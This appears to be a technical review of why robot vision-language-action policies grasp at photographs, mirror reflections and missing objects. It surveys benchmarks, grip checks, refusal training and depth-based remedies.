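The most direct test would be to add demonstrations in which a picture lies on the table and the operator leaves it alone. Researchers have done something similar for depth estimation. Yao and colleagues marked the pictures in more than 176,000 video frames, fitted a plane to the surface around each one, and corrected the depth values so that the picture lay on that plane. Nguyen and colleagues added a small set of trainable parameters to Depth Anything V2 and penalised false relief inside the illusions, while keeping the network's estimates elsewhere close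 to the originals. Both methods teach a network that certain pictures are flat, but they do not teach a robot what to do about them.

*RationalVLA* (2025) trains a policy to reject defective instructions while still carrying out valid ones. A photograph of an apple presents a different problem, because "pick up the apple" is a sensible instruction and the image appears to confirm that an apple is there.

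Training a robot to refuse can make it refuse too often. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a simulated agent had to search for an object and report "not found" if it was absent. Simply adding that answer to the available actions and training by imitation could make the agent give up too early. A grasping policy trained to leave pictures alone might similarly start ignoring real apples. It might also learn to avoid anything on white paper instead of learning to tell whether an apple is solid. Experimenters could check for both problems by including trials with a real apple, some on the bare table and some on a sheet of white paper.

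## Why can a smooth, feasible movement end at nothing?

A robot arm can reach for an empty spot as smoothly as it reaches for an apple. Whether the arm can make a movement depends on its joints and the obstacles around it, not on whether there is anything to grasp at the end. Many robot systems have no step that checks for an object there.

### Feasibility and existence

Let τ be a planned movement, l the instruction and s the actual state of the workspace. Two yes-or-no tests apply to the movement:

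- F(τ, s) = 1 if every joint stays within its limits, every point is within reach, the arm hits no obstacle and the motion is smooth enough for the motors.
- E(τ, l, s) = 1 if a solid object that fits the instruction is at the place where the gripper closes.

The robot can pick up an apple only if both tests give 1. Suppose they do, and someone then replaces the apple with a photograph of it. E drops to 0. The joint limits, reach and smoothness stay the same, because none of them depends on the apple. A collision becomes less likely, if anything, since a sheet of paper takes up almost no room. F is therefore 1 in both scenes, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

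This argument applies to a fixed movement. A planner that computes a new grasp for the photograph may aim at the tabletop itself, which could require the fingertips to enter the table. The collision test would reject that grasp, but it would reject a similar grasp on a real bank card for the same reason.

### Movements that break physical limits

The action hallucinations that Soh and Lim study are movements with F = 0. They describe three barriers that lead policies to produce these invalid movements, and none requires a mistake about what is in the scene. A reach for a photograph, by contrast, usually has F = 1 and E = 0.

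The topological barrier affects policies that turn random numbers into movements, as π0.5 does. Suppose a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or on the right. Some random inputs produce the left-hand route and others the right-hand one. In these policies, a small change in the input makes a small change in the movement, so somewhere between the two groups are inputs that send the robot into the island. For two equally likely routes, Soh and Lim's lower bound on the probability H of an invalid movement reduces to

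H ≥ 1 − 2Φ(−W/L),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, 2W is the gap between the two sets of safe movements, and L limits how fast the movement can change with the input. If W/L is 0.1, at least about 8% of movements are invalid. The policy can avoid this by always going left, but it then loses the other route. Another way out is to choose a side in a separate step before generating the movement.

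The precision barrier matters when the robot has to touch something. The fingers must reach a surface without pushing into it, so only a thin layer of the possible movements is valid. If a movement must be accurate to within δ in c independent directions, the chance that it is valid is at most proportional to δ^c times how densely the policy concentrates its movements near that layer. With c = 3, halving δ means the policy must concentrate its movements eight times as densely to keep the same bound.

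Long tasks also face the horizon barrier. If each step keeps the task on course with probability at most γ, the chance of completing T steps is at most γ^T. Even with γ = 0.99, the chance of completing 100 steps is at most about 37%.

Soh and Lim give their idealised policy perfect knowledge of the scene so that they can study how it generates movements without errors of perception. A policy that reaches for a photograph, by contrast, may generate the movement well and be wrong only about the scene. Overcoming all three barriers would then only make its reach for the photograph more accurate.

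Their analysis of planners that generate candidate plans and check them also implies that more computation can make an error more likely when the target is a picture. No plan can pick up a photographed apple, so the planner should give up. Suppose its checker wrongly accepts 2% of bad plans, independently each time. After 50 candidates, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If the checker uses the same colour image as the policy, it may accept the first plan it receives.

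### Reaching from memory

Imitation training does not test for E either, because a movement that ends on nothing can resemble the operator's actions as closely as one that ends on an apple. The policy learns to move smoothly from the demonstrations, so smoothness is weak evidence about the scene in front of the robot.

*LIBERO-PRO* shows one example, the grasp at the missing salad dressing, only in images from a single task, without a count of trials. The paper measures success after the testers moved objects, rather than removed them, using three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5) and 50 simulated episodes per task. All three succeed more than 90% of the time on the original benchmark, LIBERO, whose test scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes. When the testers moved the objects in one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did. In a test with gradually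 larger shifts, success fell to zero beyond about 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for π0.5.

Those figures count completed tasks, so they don't show where the arm went. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded where the gripper first closed when six VLAs had to fetch an object that had swapped places with another. Five of them closed at the object's old place in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, closed at the old place in 121 of 200 episodes and on the moved object in 42. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a similar result for a fruit-sorting policy, which grasped a relocated fruit in 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for its original location.

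In the swap test, another object stood at the old place, so the gripper did not close on empty space. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that left the old place empty. When the target was more than 30 centimetres from the old place, π0.5 reached the target in 24% of 100 episodes, π0-FAST in 3%, and the other four policies in none. These rates count only how often the gripper closed on the target, not how often it closed on the empty spot.

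The swap test also gives a rough idea of how much a reach reveals about the scene. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(reach | target there) / P(reach | target elsewhere),

where the odds are those that the target is in its usual place, and "reach" means that the gripper closes there. π0 did so in all 200 episodes with the target in place and in 197 of 200 after the swap. The ratio is about 1.02, so an observer who started at 50% would move to only 50.4%. For π0.5 the ratio is about 1.7, which would take the observer to about 62%. The ratios might be different with nothing at the old place, but they show how weak the evidence from a well-formed movement can be.

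These results make memory of position a serious alternative explanation for any reach towards a picture. Zhang and colleagues found two forms of this memory when they kept a scene the same but asked for a different object in it. Despite the new instruction, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the location for the scene's original task in every episode, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training, even though it was somewhere else in this scene.

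The second pattern could mislead an experimenter. Suppose a robot reaches for a photograph of an apple at the apple's usual place, and stops doing so when the instruction changes to "pick up the banana". A robot that remembers a place for each word would move the same way even if the photograph weren't there, so this behavior doesn't show that the robot matched the word "apple" to the photograph.

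Moving the photograph can also mislead, because a policy that keeps returning to the old place will not reach for the photograph and will appear to pass the test. The experimenter also needs trials with a real apple at the new place. If the robot doesn't reach for the real apple either, the test doesn't show that it can tell a photograph from an apple.

Memory and appearance can also guide a movement together. In the test that left the old place empty, π0 reached 42.5% of targets that had moved less than 20 centimetres and none that had moved further. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an instruction may take the arm to a familiar area, where the camera images guide smaller corrections. A photograph a few centimetres from the usual place might attract the gripper during those corrections, even if it could not have drawn the arm across the table.

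The group also tested two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement in π0.5, one direct and one through the parts of the network that represent the image. They blocked each route in turn and counted how often the gripper closed on the moved object, using a stricter criterion. The count was 29 in 200 episodes with neither route blocked, 0 with the image route blocked, and 64 with the direct route blocked. When the object was in its usual place, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes.

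The group then strengthened the image route and suppressed the direct route while the policy was running. On the ten tasks with swapped objects, π0.5 reached the target in 52.6% of episodes, up from 22.0%. The same adjustment might make pictures more of a problem, because it makes the policy respond more strongly to whatever in the image matches the object's name, and a good photograph may match it nearly as well as the object does. Nobody seems to have tested this, but anyone who reduces a policy's reliance on memory should probably test it with pictures afterwards.

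### After the gripper closes on nothing

Some policies carry on with the task after an empty grasp. Lee and colleagues call the empty grasp itself a grasp hallucination and distinguish two later forms of state hallucination. In a transport hallucination, the closed gripper moves towards the destination while the object stays where it was. In a place hallucination, the gripper opens at the destination with nothing to release.

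The group measured these errors in simulated pick-and-place tasks. They tested OpenVLA on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with visual changes, and π0.5 on RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each error or success occurred, before and after the group's remedy.

| | OpenVLA, before | OpenVLA, after | π0.5, before | π0.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp hallucination | 70.0 | 44.0 | 39.0 | 22.9 |
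| Transport hallucination | 38.0 | 20.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Place hallucination | 16.0 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Task success | 26.0 | 58.0 | 41.9 | 54.3 |

Before the remedy, in a little over half of the runs where OpenVLA grasped at nothing, it went on to move its empty gripper as if carrying an object. For π0.5, this happened in about a fifth of such runs at most. An empty grasp did not always ruin the task. In 10% of all runs, OpenVLA closed on nothing at some point but eventually succeeded. Such a recovery needs a real object, so it could not happen with a photograph.

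To reduce the errors, Lee and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a policy's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. They chose the five features most active in failed runs with hallucinations and the five most active in clean successes. They then trained the policy to weaken the failure features and strengthen the success features. In 50 runs on a real arm, split across both models, clean successes rose by an average of 20 percentage points and failures with hallucinations fell by 22. A cruder method, which trained the policy away from its actions in the failed runs, left OpenVLA with no successes and more hallucinations than before.

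It is unclear whether the remedy would help with pictures. In the failed runs, the policies attended less to the target and the gripper and more to the background. A policy that reaches for a photograph might instead attend closely to the pictured object, and different features could then be involved. The training runs also came from tasks with a real object to pick up, so they included no grasp that the robot should never have started.

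*ReViP* (2026) studies a related error, "false completion", in which the robot declares success although a disturbance or its own mistake has undone the task. In one test, the object drops partway through. A robot that made the same error after grasping at a photograph of an apple would report that the apple was in the basket.

### Checking the grip

A robot can check fairly easily whether it is holding something. The simplest check is the width of the closed gripper, because the fingers stop about 8 centimetres apart on an 8-centimetre apple but meet if nothing is between them. The load during the lift is another clue, since an apple weighs perhaps 150 grams and a sheet of office paper about 5. A camera can also show whether the object rises with the hand. In their mirror experiments, Liu and colleagues separately record the lifts in which they could not confirm that the object moved with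 the gripper.

In *AGM*, Gao, Ni and colleagues (2026) combine gripper width with camera tracking. Their system gives an existing VLA one step of a task at a time, such as picking up a red cube for the second time, and normally moves to the next step only when there is evidence that the current one worked. It uses the gripper's width to judge whether the hand is holding something. A gripper that closes below 0.008 on a normalised scale counts as empty, and any change of state must last five camera frames before the system accepts it.

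If the gripper seems to be holding something, the system waits until the hand has risen 3 centimetres. Software then uses video of the lift to track a grid of 36 points around the place where the gripper closed. It discards points that are no longer visible, keeps the third that rose the most (at least six points), and takes the median of their movements. If the median is at least 4 pixels, the grasp counts as successful. Otherwise the task stays at the same step and the policy tries again.

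Tests of the system used two tasks in which the robot must repeat an action an exact number of times. In simulation, π0.5 alone succeeded 43% of the time at moving a cube repeatedly and 30% at filling a bin. With the added checks it reached 100% and 84%, and results on a real robot were similar. With a simpler test of gripper load and hand height in place of the point tracking, the scores were still 98% and 78%, so most of the gain did not depend on tracking the object.

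If the fingers closed completely while trying to grasp a flat photograph, the system would count the hand as empty and keep the task at the same step, and the policy would probably reach for the photograph again. If they gathered up a thick fold of paper, the gripper might seem to be holding something, and the tracked points would rise with the paper. The grasp check could then pass, because it tests whether something has risen with the hand, not whether it is an apple. A carton with an apple printed on it would pass even more easily.

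The rule for repeated failures is also risky when the object does not exist. Gao and colleagues let the task continue after three rejected grasps in a row, so that a faulty check cannot block it forever. This is reasonable when the robot may already be holding a real cube, but if it has been reaching for a photograph of an apple, it could move on to the placing step with nothing in its hand.

A better rule for pictures would treat repeated empty grasps at one place as evidence that nothing is there. Suppose a robot misses a real apple 20% of the time, and the misses are independent. If it gives up after three empty grasps, it will wrongly abandon a real apple in 0.2^3, or 0.8%, of cases. The figure would be higher for an apple in an awkward position, where one miss makes another more likely. The rule would still have cut short DexVLA's repeated attempts at the photographed detergent.

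These checks could not have prevented the first attempt, because all of them need the fingers to close and most also need the hand to rise. By then the robot may have creased the photograph or pressed its fingers into a screen. Preventing the reach requires a check before contact.

### Refusing requests for absent objects

Another approach is to train the policy to decline a request when the object is missing. Most VLAs have not been trained to do this because, as *Leap-VLA* (2026) points out, the instructions in their training data always match the scene.

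In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight VLAs on impossible instructions in LIBERO scenes. In one group of tests, they replaced an object in the instruction with something that was absent or that the robot could not identify in the scene. On average, the policies still completed the original task in 64% of these episodes. Across all types of impossible instruction, even the failures often began with a normal approach to the original target. An empty gripper therefore does not necessarily mean that the robot refused to act, which also matters when scoring tests with pictures.

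Hou and colleagues also tried telling the policies to check whether the task made sense before acting, but this did not reliably help. For π0-FAST, it reduced completion of the original task under impossible instructions by about 21 percentage points, but it also reduced success on valid instructions by about 39 points.

Training can do much better, at least in simulation. *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) trained a VLA on a mixture of valid requests and requests involving objects that were not there. Some of the latter were plausible. If told to close a safe in a scene that contained only a jar, the model should reply that it sees no safe and ask whether the user means the jar. Others were absurd, such as "open the top elephant", and the model should decline them.

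The group tested the method on nine simulated tasks with 25 episodes each, but not on a real robot. The model detected 100% of the plausible false requests and about 98% of the absurd ones, while a similar model without this training detected none. On valid requests it succeeded 43% of the time, against 39% for the comparison model. Both rates are low, but learning to refuse did not obviously reduce the model's success on valid requests.

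A picture of the missing object could well prevent this kind of refusal, since the model gets only a colour image of the scene from one camera. If a realistic photograph of a safe stood beside the jar, "I don't see a safe" would be wrong in a sense, and the model might try to close the photographed door. Hsieh and colleagues tested requests with no matching object in view, so their results don't cover this case.

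The model might also refuse for the poor reason that the request doesn't usually go with the scene. Each task in the experiment has its own typical scene, so the model could have learned to associate the jar scene with requests about jars. It would then reject a request about a safe in that scene with or without a photograph of a safe, and presumably even with a real safe in view. Testing the same request with a real safe, a photograph of one and no safe would show whether the model was responding to the objects in the scene.

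Refusal benchmarks would need to specify how they treat pictures. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests whether robotic agents decline unsuitable instructions, has a "Missing Referent" category for requests that mention something not present in the observed scene. A request for a photographed apple belongs there if "present" means physically present, but a model that lists what it can see in its input image might reasonably include the apple.

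The training method in *Leap-VLA* offers a possible way to teach the difference. It pairs scenes with instructions from other tasks, keeps the pairs in which at least one object is missing, and labels them with an idle action. It identifies missing objects from the simulator's object list instead of the camera image. Developers could add pictures of apples to the walls, papers and boxes in such scenes. The list would still contain no apple, so the software could label these examples correctly without anyone checking the images.

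## Do robots reach for mirror reflections too?

Robots complete far fewer tasks when there is a mirror in the workspace, and some of their mistakes look like attempts to grasp a reflection. The main evidence is RoboDojo-Mirror, a set of tests that Liu and colleagues published in November 2026. It is much larger than either picture test. But an upright mirror is also an obstacle, and the real object is still on the table, so a failed task doesn't necessarily mean the robot reached for the reflection.

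### How a reflection differs from a picture

Light from an apple bounces off a flat mirror and reaches the camera as if it had come from a point behind the glass, as far behind it as the apple is in front. A physics text from Oregon State University calls the reflection a virtual image, because no light travels to where the image appears.

A reflection, like a photograph, shows an apple where there is nothing to hold, but stereo cameras place the two at different depths. In the earlier example with two cameras 50 centimetres above a table, a photograph lying on the table has the same disparity as the tabletop, 72 pixels. If the tabletop is a mirror and a 7-centimetre apple stands on it, the reflection of the apple's top appears 7 centimetres below the surface. That is 57 centimetres from the cameras, which gives a disparity of about 63 pixels.

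Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026) used this difference to tell the two apart in *Less Than Meets the Eye*. They filmed a photo on a monitor and a wall mirror with a hand-held camera. Their software predicted how the image would change after a camera movement if the scene were real, a flat panel or a mirror, and picked the best match. It was right in about 90% of cases for the monitor and 88% for the mirror. With random rather than chosen movements, it was right in only 33% of cases for the mirror. The group also fixed a small light to the camera, because only a mirror would reflect it in the right place. The cases came from just two recordings, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work in other rooms.

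### Five policies and three kinds of mirror

Liu and colleagues chose eight of the 42 simulated tasks in *RoboDojo*, including stacking blocks, folding clothes, inserting tubes and pressing buttons according to a number. They ran each task without a mirror, with one upright mirror at the edge of the table, with two upright mirrors at right angles, and with a mirrored tabletop. The robot and objects started in the same positions in all four conditions.

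The five policies work in different ways. WALL-OSS is a VLA. VPP2 and Awomo-0.5 are world action models, which predict future camera images as well as actions. Rex-M1 Preview is another pretrained robot policy. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, moved the simulated arms by calling software tools and received new images after each movement. All five used colour images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and none had extra training with mirrors.

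The first four policies ran 120 episodes per condition, covering eight tasks in five layouts with three random seeds. Astra ran each task once in each layout, for 40 episodes per condition. The table shows success rates in per cent and the average drop in percentage points with its 95% confidence interval.

| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
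| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 46.9 (38.3 to 55.3) |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 40.6 (34.2 to 46.9) |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 50.0 (42.2 to 58.1) |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 56.7 (48.3 to 65.0) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 10.8 (1.7 to 20.0) |

The baselines are high partly because the group favoured tasks that policies already performed well on. On the full set of simulated tasks, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranked Astra first with a success rate of only 22.48%. Choosing easier tasks makes sense, since a policy that always fails can't get worse, but the drops may differ in size on harder tasks.

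Astra's smaller drop is probably real, because its interval lies entirely below the other four. It is less clear how much of the drop is due to mirrors. With one mirror, Astra succeeded in 25 episodes instead of 26. It also hit the mirrors more often than any other policy, in 55% of episodes with one mirror and 85% with two, but it often succeeded anyway. Astra could look again after each movement and make up to 100 decisions per episode, which may have helped it recover. Liu and colleagues warn against ranking the policies by these results, because the policies had different time budgets.

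The results for individual tasks suggest that reaching for reflections does not explain every failure. In the button task, which involves no grasping, Rex-M1 Preview succeeded in all 15 episodes without a mirror and in none with any of the mirrors. The robot may have reached for reflected buttons, but the mirror also filled part of the image with an unfamiliar scene, which alone might have disrupted the policy.

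### Obstacle or reflection?

To separate the effect of the reflection from that of the obstacle, Liu and colleagues replaced the upright mirrors with matte panels of the same shape, textured like pale granite. They tested only WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 this way, again with 120 episodes per condition.

The paper reports how often each policy failed with the mirror but not the panel, and the reverse. Combined with the number of successes with the mirror, these counts give the success rate with the panel. With one mirror, for example, WALL-OSS succeeded in 26 episodes. It succeeded only with the panel in 9 episodes and only with the mirror in 4, so it succeeded with the panel in 26 + 9 − 4 = 31 episodes, or 25.8%. The table gives the panel success rates calculated this way for each case.

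| Policy and set-up | No mirror or panel (%) | Matte panel (%) | Mirror (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one surface | 67.5 | 25.8 | 21.7 |
| WALL-OSS, two surfaces | 67.5 | 34.2 | 15.0 |
| Awomo-0.5, one surface | 60.8 | 23.3 | 15.8 |
| Awomo-0.5, two surfaces | 60.8 | 39.2 | 6.7 |

With one surface, a plain panel did most of the damage. Making it reflective cost WALL-OSS only another 4 percentage points and Awomo-0.5 another 7.5. With two surfaces, the reflective finish cost about 19 and 33 points. The headline drops for upright mirrors therefore overstate the effect of reflections, at least for these two policies, although with two mirrors that effect is still large. (Both policies did better with two panels than with one, which is odd and suggests that the exact position of a panel matters.)

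Collisions don't explain all of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues looked at layouts where a policy succeeded with no surface and with the panel, but failed with the mirror. Depending on the policy and set-up, the robot touched neither the mirror nor the panel in 50% to 88% of these cases. They describe the failures as consistent with "spatial mislocalization", or misjudging where the real object is.

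They found a possible sign of phantom targeting in episodes where the robot touched both the mirrors and the panels. With two mirrors, WALL-OSS spent about 1.9 times as much of each episode in contact with the mirrors as with the panels, and Awomo-0.5 about 6.8 times as much. A robot that kept reaching for an object that appeared to be behind the glass would keep pressing against the glass. But the comparison covers only six episodes for WALL-OSS and seven for Awomo-0.5, and a robot might also stay in contact because it was stuck.

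The panels can't show which part of the reflection caused the problem. A mirror duplicates the target in the image, but it also duplicates the robot arm and the table and adds clutter. A mirror angled to reflect the room but not the target would be a useful further control.

A test with a T-shaped block shows that a robot obstructed by a mirror can appear to be confused by the reflection. The block touched an upright mirror, so that the block and its reflection formed one larger shape, and the robot had to push the block away from the glass. For two of the three shapes, VPP2 failed all five attempts. Covering the join between the block and its reflection with a matte patch did not help. When the researchers let the simulated arm pass through the mirror, VPP2 succeeded in all five attempts, with the reflection still in view. VPP2 may have failed earlier because it kept choosing movements that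 the glass blocked, whether or not the reflection also confused it. Astra separated the block from its reflection in all 15 of its attempts.

### Empty grasps on a mirrored tabletop

A mirrored tabletop tests grasping more cleanly because it adds no new obstacle. Liu and colleagues compared ordinary and mirrored tabletops on tube insertion, block stacking and bottle disposal. They ran 45 episodes per condition for three policies and 15 for Astra. The table shows the percentage of episodes with at least one empty close-and-lift, in which the closed gripper rose by at least 20 millimetres with no target between its fingers.

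| Policy | Success, ordinary | Success, mirrored | Empty close-and-lift, ordinary | Empty close-and-lift, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPP2 | 97.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 95.6 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 80.0 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 17.8 |
| WALL-OSS | 60.0 | 28.9 | 24.4 | 40.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |

VPP2's result is by far the clearest. It almost never failed on the ordinary table, but on the mirrored one it closed its gripper on nothing and lifted in 43 of 45 episodes. The other increases are modest. Astra's empty lifts rose from two episodes to four, and WALL-OSS's increase came entirely from block stacking. Awomo-0.5's empty lifts in block stacking fell from two on the ordinary table to none on the mirrored one, even though it no longer completed the task at all.

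When a gripper comes up empty, the miss alone doesn't show what the robot was reaching for. Suppose a camera is 50 centimetres above a mirrored table and 50 centimetres to one side of a 7-centimetre apple. The line from the camera to the reflection of the apple's top crosses the tabletop about 6 centimetres short of the apple's centre. A policy that treated the reflection as an object on the table would close its gripper there, but so would one that aimed for the real apple and misjudged its distance by 6 centimetres. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap between the gripper and a real tube in their illustrated example as spatial mislocalization.

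Recorded gripper positions could help separate the two explanations. If a policy is reaching for the reflection, its error should change predictably with the object's height and the camera's position.

### Real arms, and reflections as clues

The group also tested π0.5 and FastWAM, a world action model, on a real Franka arm. Both policies used two colour cameras, with depth readings turned off. The group ran four tasks, with ten trials per task in each condition.

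| Policy | No mirror | Upright mirror | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 77.5% | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| FastWAM | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |

On the real arm, both policies stacked blocks in eight of ten trials without a mirror and in none on the mirrored tabletop, so the drop is not just a product of simulation. Its cause is harder to determine than in the simulated tests, because the group used no matte panels and did not report how often the gripper closed on nothing.

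A reflection can also help a robot, because it shows where a hidden object is. In another simulated test, Liu and colleagues hid cups and blocks from the head camera, leaving only their reflections in view, though the wrist cameras could still see some of the real objects. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 touched a real cup in at most 27% of episodes and never completed the task. Astra touched one every time but completed the task in only one of five episodes. Adding a sentence saying that the visible objects were virtual images in a mirror did not reliably help any of the three.

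In *Being-M0.7*, Yue, Li and colleagues (2026) had much better results with humanoid robots that had to walk to a table, locate a hidden toy from its reflection, and grasp it. Two of the four policies succeeded in all five trials, a third in two trials, and the fourth in one. The scores were almost the same when the toy was in plain view, at five, five, three and two. The mirror seems to have added little difficulty, although the toy may have come into direct view as the robot approached. Reflections don't always mislead policies, and it probably matters a lot whether a policy has practised with them.

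### When appearance and depth disagree

Adding depth readings may not solve the problem, because mirrors cause errors in depth sensors too. Light from the sensor can travel to the mirror, on to an object and back, so the sensor measures the whole path and places the object behind the mirror. *Mirror3D* (2021) found that such errors were common in popular datasets of colour and depth images.

In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can cope with this conflict. Their MIRA-Bench contains 1,011 images with depth maps, from 525 real scenes with mirrors, glass, water, screens and other reflective surfaces. Its 14,140 questions fall into eight categories. Some ask whether an object is visible directly, in a reflection or both. Others ask where the real object is, or whether moving the camera in a certain direction would risk a collision.

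The best of the ten models, Gemini-3.8-Flash, answered 40.1% correctly, compared with 90.7% for people and 14.1% for random guessing. The models did badly even though the reflective areas were marked in the images, so finding the mirror was not the main difficulty. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 37.4% on whether an object was visible directly or in a reflection, while people scored 92.3%. To get any credit on this measure, a model had to answer three related questions about the same object correctly.

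Yin and colleagues then compared one smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, with and without depth maps. Its overall score barely changed with depth maps, from 30.3% to 29.6%, but its score on collision risk fell from 52.6% to 36.0%. As a control, they gave four models 10,000 spatial questions about scenes without reflections, and adding depth changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The extra image alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in the collision-risk score. However, the drop was in one category for one model, and the same model got slightly better at judging whether objects were reachable.

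People scored 90.7% overall with the depth maps and 85.0% without them. The maps are evidently useful, even in scenes with mirrors, to a viewer who knows when to distrust them. MIRA-Bench uses still images and written answers, so it can't show what a robot would do.

### What carries over to pictures

VPP2's behaviour on the mirrored tabletop is the result most relevant to pictures. VPP2 handled real objects almost perfectly, but when the image was misleading, it closed its gripper on nothing and lifted in nearly every episode. It is also much newer than the policies that failed the picture tests, so it is not clear that newer designs avoid this kind of error.

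The size of the drops seen with mirrors can't be applied to photographs. A mirror changes a large part of the image and moves as the robot moves, while a sheet of paper changes one small patch, so a photograph might cause far less general disruption. But a photograph is located where it appears to be, within reach of the gripper, and it can show the only apple in view. In the main mirror tests, the real target was always present alongside its reflection.

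The depth method that works better on pictures may do worse on mirrors. Yao and colleagues fooled single-image depth networks with pictures and screens, but found that matching between two views tends to fail on mirrors and glass instead. A good depth sensor should correctly place a matte print on the table, but may place a reflection behind the mirror. A robot with such a sensor could ignore every photograph and still reach for reflections. Single-image networks have trouble with both pictures and mirrors. Karim and colleagues tested twelve of them and found larger errors inside the picture than around it in 47% of images of printed sheets on a table. On images of real mirrors, the networks placed the surface behind the glass 37% of the time.

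An experimenter could compare pictures and reflections by adding a condition to RoboDojo-Mirror that uses a matte panel printed with exactly what the head camera sees in the mirror at the start of the episode. The camera's first image would be nearly the same in both cases, but the printed scene would not move with the arm and would have no depth. If a policy failed equally often with the print and the mirror, and less often with a plain panel, the mirror results would be much better evidence of how policies respond to pictures.

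## Does three-dimensional input stop a policy from reaching for pictures?

Three-dimensional input can help, but it doesn't guarantee that a policy won't reach for pictures. The two policies that passed the picture tests had information about shape, PointVLA from a depth camera and GP3 from several colour views. But both also received colour images in which the picture looked like the real object, so their behaviour depended on how they had been trained to combine shape and colour. Other experiments show that a policy can receive depth readings and hardly use them.

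### Adding a point cloud to a trained VLA

Li and colleagues designed PointVLA to add shape information to DexVLA without losing what it had already learned from colour images. The images and the instruction still go through the vision-language model and on to the action expert. Separately, an overhead depth camera supplies a point cloud, which a small convolutional network reduces to 128 numbers. They trained this network from scratch because networks pretrained on other three-dimensional data made the policy worse.

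Adapters then add this summary of the scene to five of the action expert's 32 blocks. In simplified form, each of the five blocks computes

h′ = h + A(p),

where h is the block's usual output, p is the summary of the point cloud, and A is the adapter for that block. The group's diagram labels one layer of the adapter "Zero Linear". Layers with that name normally start with all their weights at zero, so the policy would begin training with the same behaviour as DexVLA and gradually learn a correction.

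To choose the five blocks, the group ran DexVLA on a shirt-folding task and skipped one block at a time. The first 11 blocks were crucial, and without them the gripper did not close tightly. Most later blocks could be skipped individually, and the policy still worked with up to five in a row missing. The group therefore put the new features into five of these later blocks, where they were least likely to disrupt existing skills. They froze the rest of the action expert except its final layers, and kept the vision-language model trainable so that it could learn new instructions.

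Li and colleagues considered feeding the point cloud directly into the vision-language model, but there is far less three-dimensional robot data than image data. Training on so little could make the model overfit or forget what it had learned from images. *PointACT* (Chen, Pacaud and Schmid, 2026) later supported this concern. On ten simulated tasks, feeding point features into one VLA's main model cut its average success from 73.2% to 18.6%. Adding them to a separate action expert in another VLA raised success from 50.8% to 69.7%, and a design that gave the action expert finer detail reached 82.3%. On an easier benchmark, both ways of adding points helped slightly.

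Because PointVLA keeps DexVLA's colour pathway, the usual output h presumably still contains whatever made DexVLA reach for a photo on the conveyor belt, and the correction A(p) has to be strong enough to prevent the movement. The test with raised bread suggests that the correction can have a large effect, because PointVLA adjusted its gripper and picked the bread up where DexVLA had failed. But adjusting the height of a grasp is easier than cancelling it, and the paper doesn't give the number of trials for this test.

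### Getting shape from several colour images

GP3 has no depth sensor. Qian and colleagues started with VGGT, a pretrained network that reconstructs a scene in three dimensions from several photographs. Some of its layers process each image separately. Others compare parts of different images, which lets the network use parallax to estimate distances.

The group first adapted this network to robot scenes, using about 150,000 simulated frames and 20,000 real ones. Training minimised

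L = L_camera + L_depth,

where the first term measures errors in the estimated camera parameters and the second measures errors in depth. The depth term also penalises wrong changes in distance between neighbouring pixels. This is useful for telling a paper ball from a print, because the distance changes abruptly at the edge of a real ball but not at the edge of a printed one. On two unfamiliar simulated tasks, the adapted network's reconstruction error was about 72% lower than the original's.

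In the second stage, the policy learned from demonstrations. It does not receive a finished depth map, only the internal features from which the network can estimate one. The instruction changes these features according to

F′ = γ ⊙ F + β,

where F is the set of features, γ and β are lists of numbers calculated from the instruction, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. GP3 applies this step only in the layers that compare views, so that the instruction can emphasise the relevant parts of the scene. A smaller network combines the result with the positions of the robot's joints and outputs a movement. The encoder continues to change during this stage, and the loss compares only the robot's actions with the operator's. Nothing in that loss requires the features to keep representing depth accurately, although they evidently remained useful.

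A policy has to compare its camera views and use the result. Having several views is not enough, as the failures of Diffusion Policy and SPA with the printed ball showed. SPA seems to have made some use of the extra cameras, since it picked up a real ball in 7 of 20 trials with three cameras and 3 of 20 with one, but a difference this small could be chance. Qian and colleagues consider SPA's spatial features too coarse for precise tasks.

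Extra views can make a policy worse. On 15 simulated tasks, an early version of GP3 without the adapted encoder succeeded 56.0% of the time with one view, 66.1% with two and 61.8% with four. The complete design improved with each increase in views, from 76.0% with one to 81.6% with two and 83.9% with four.

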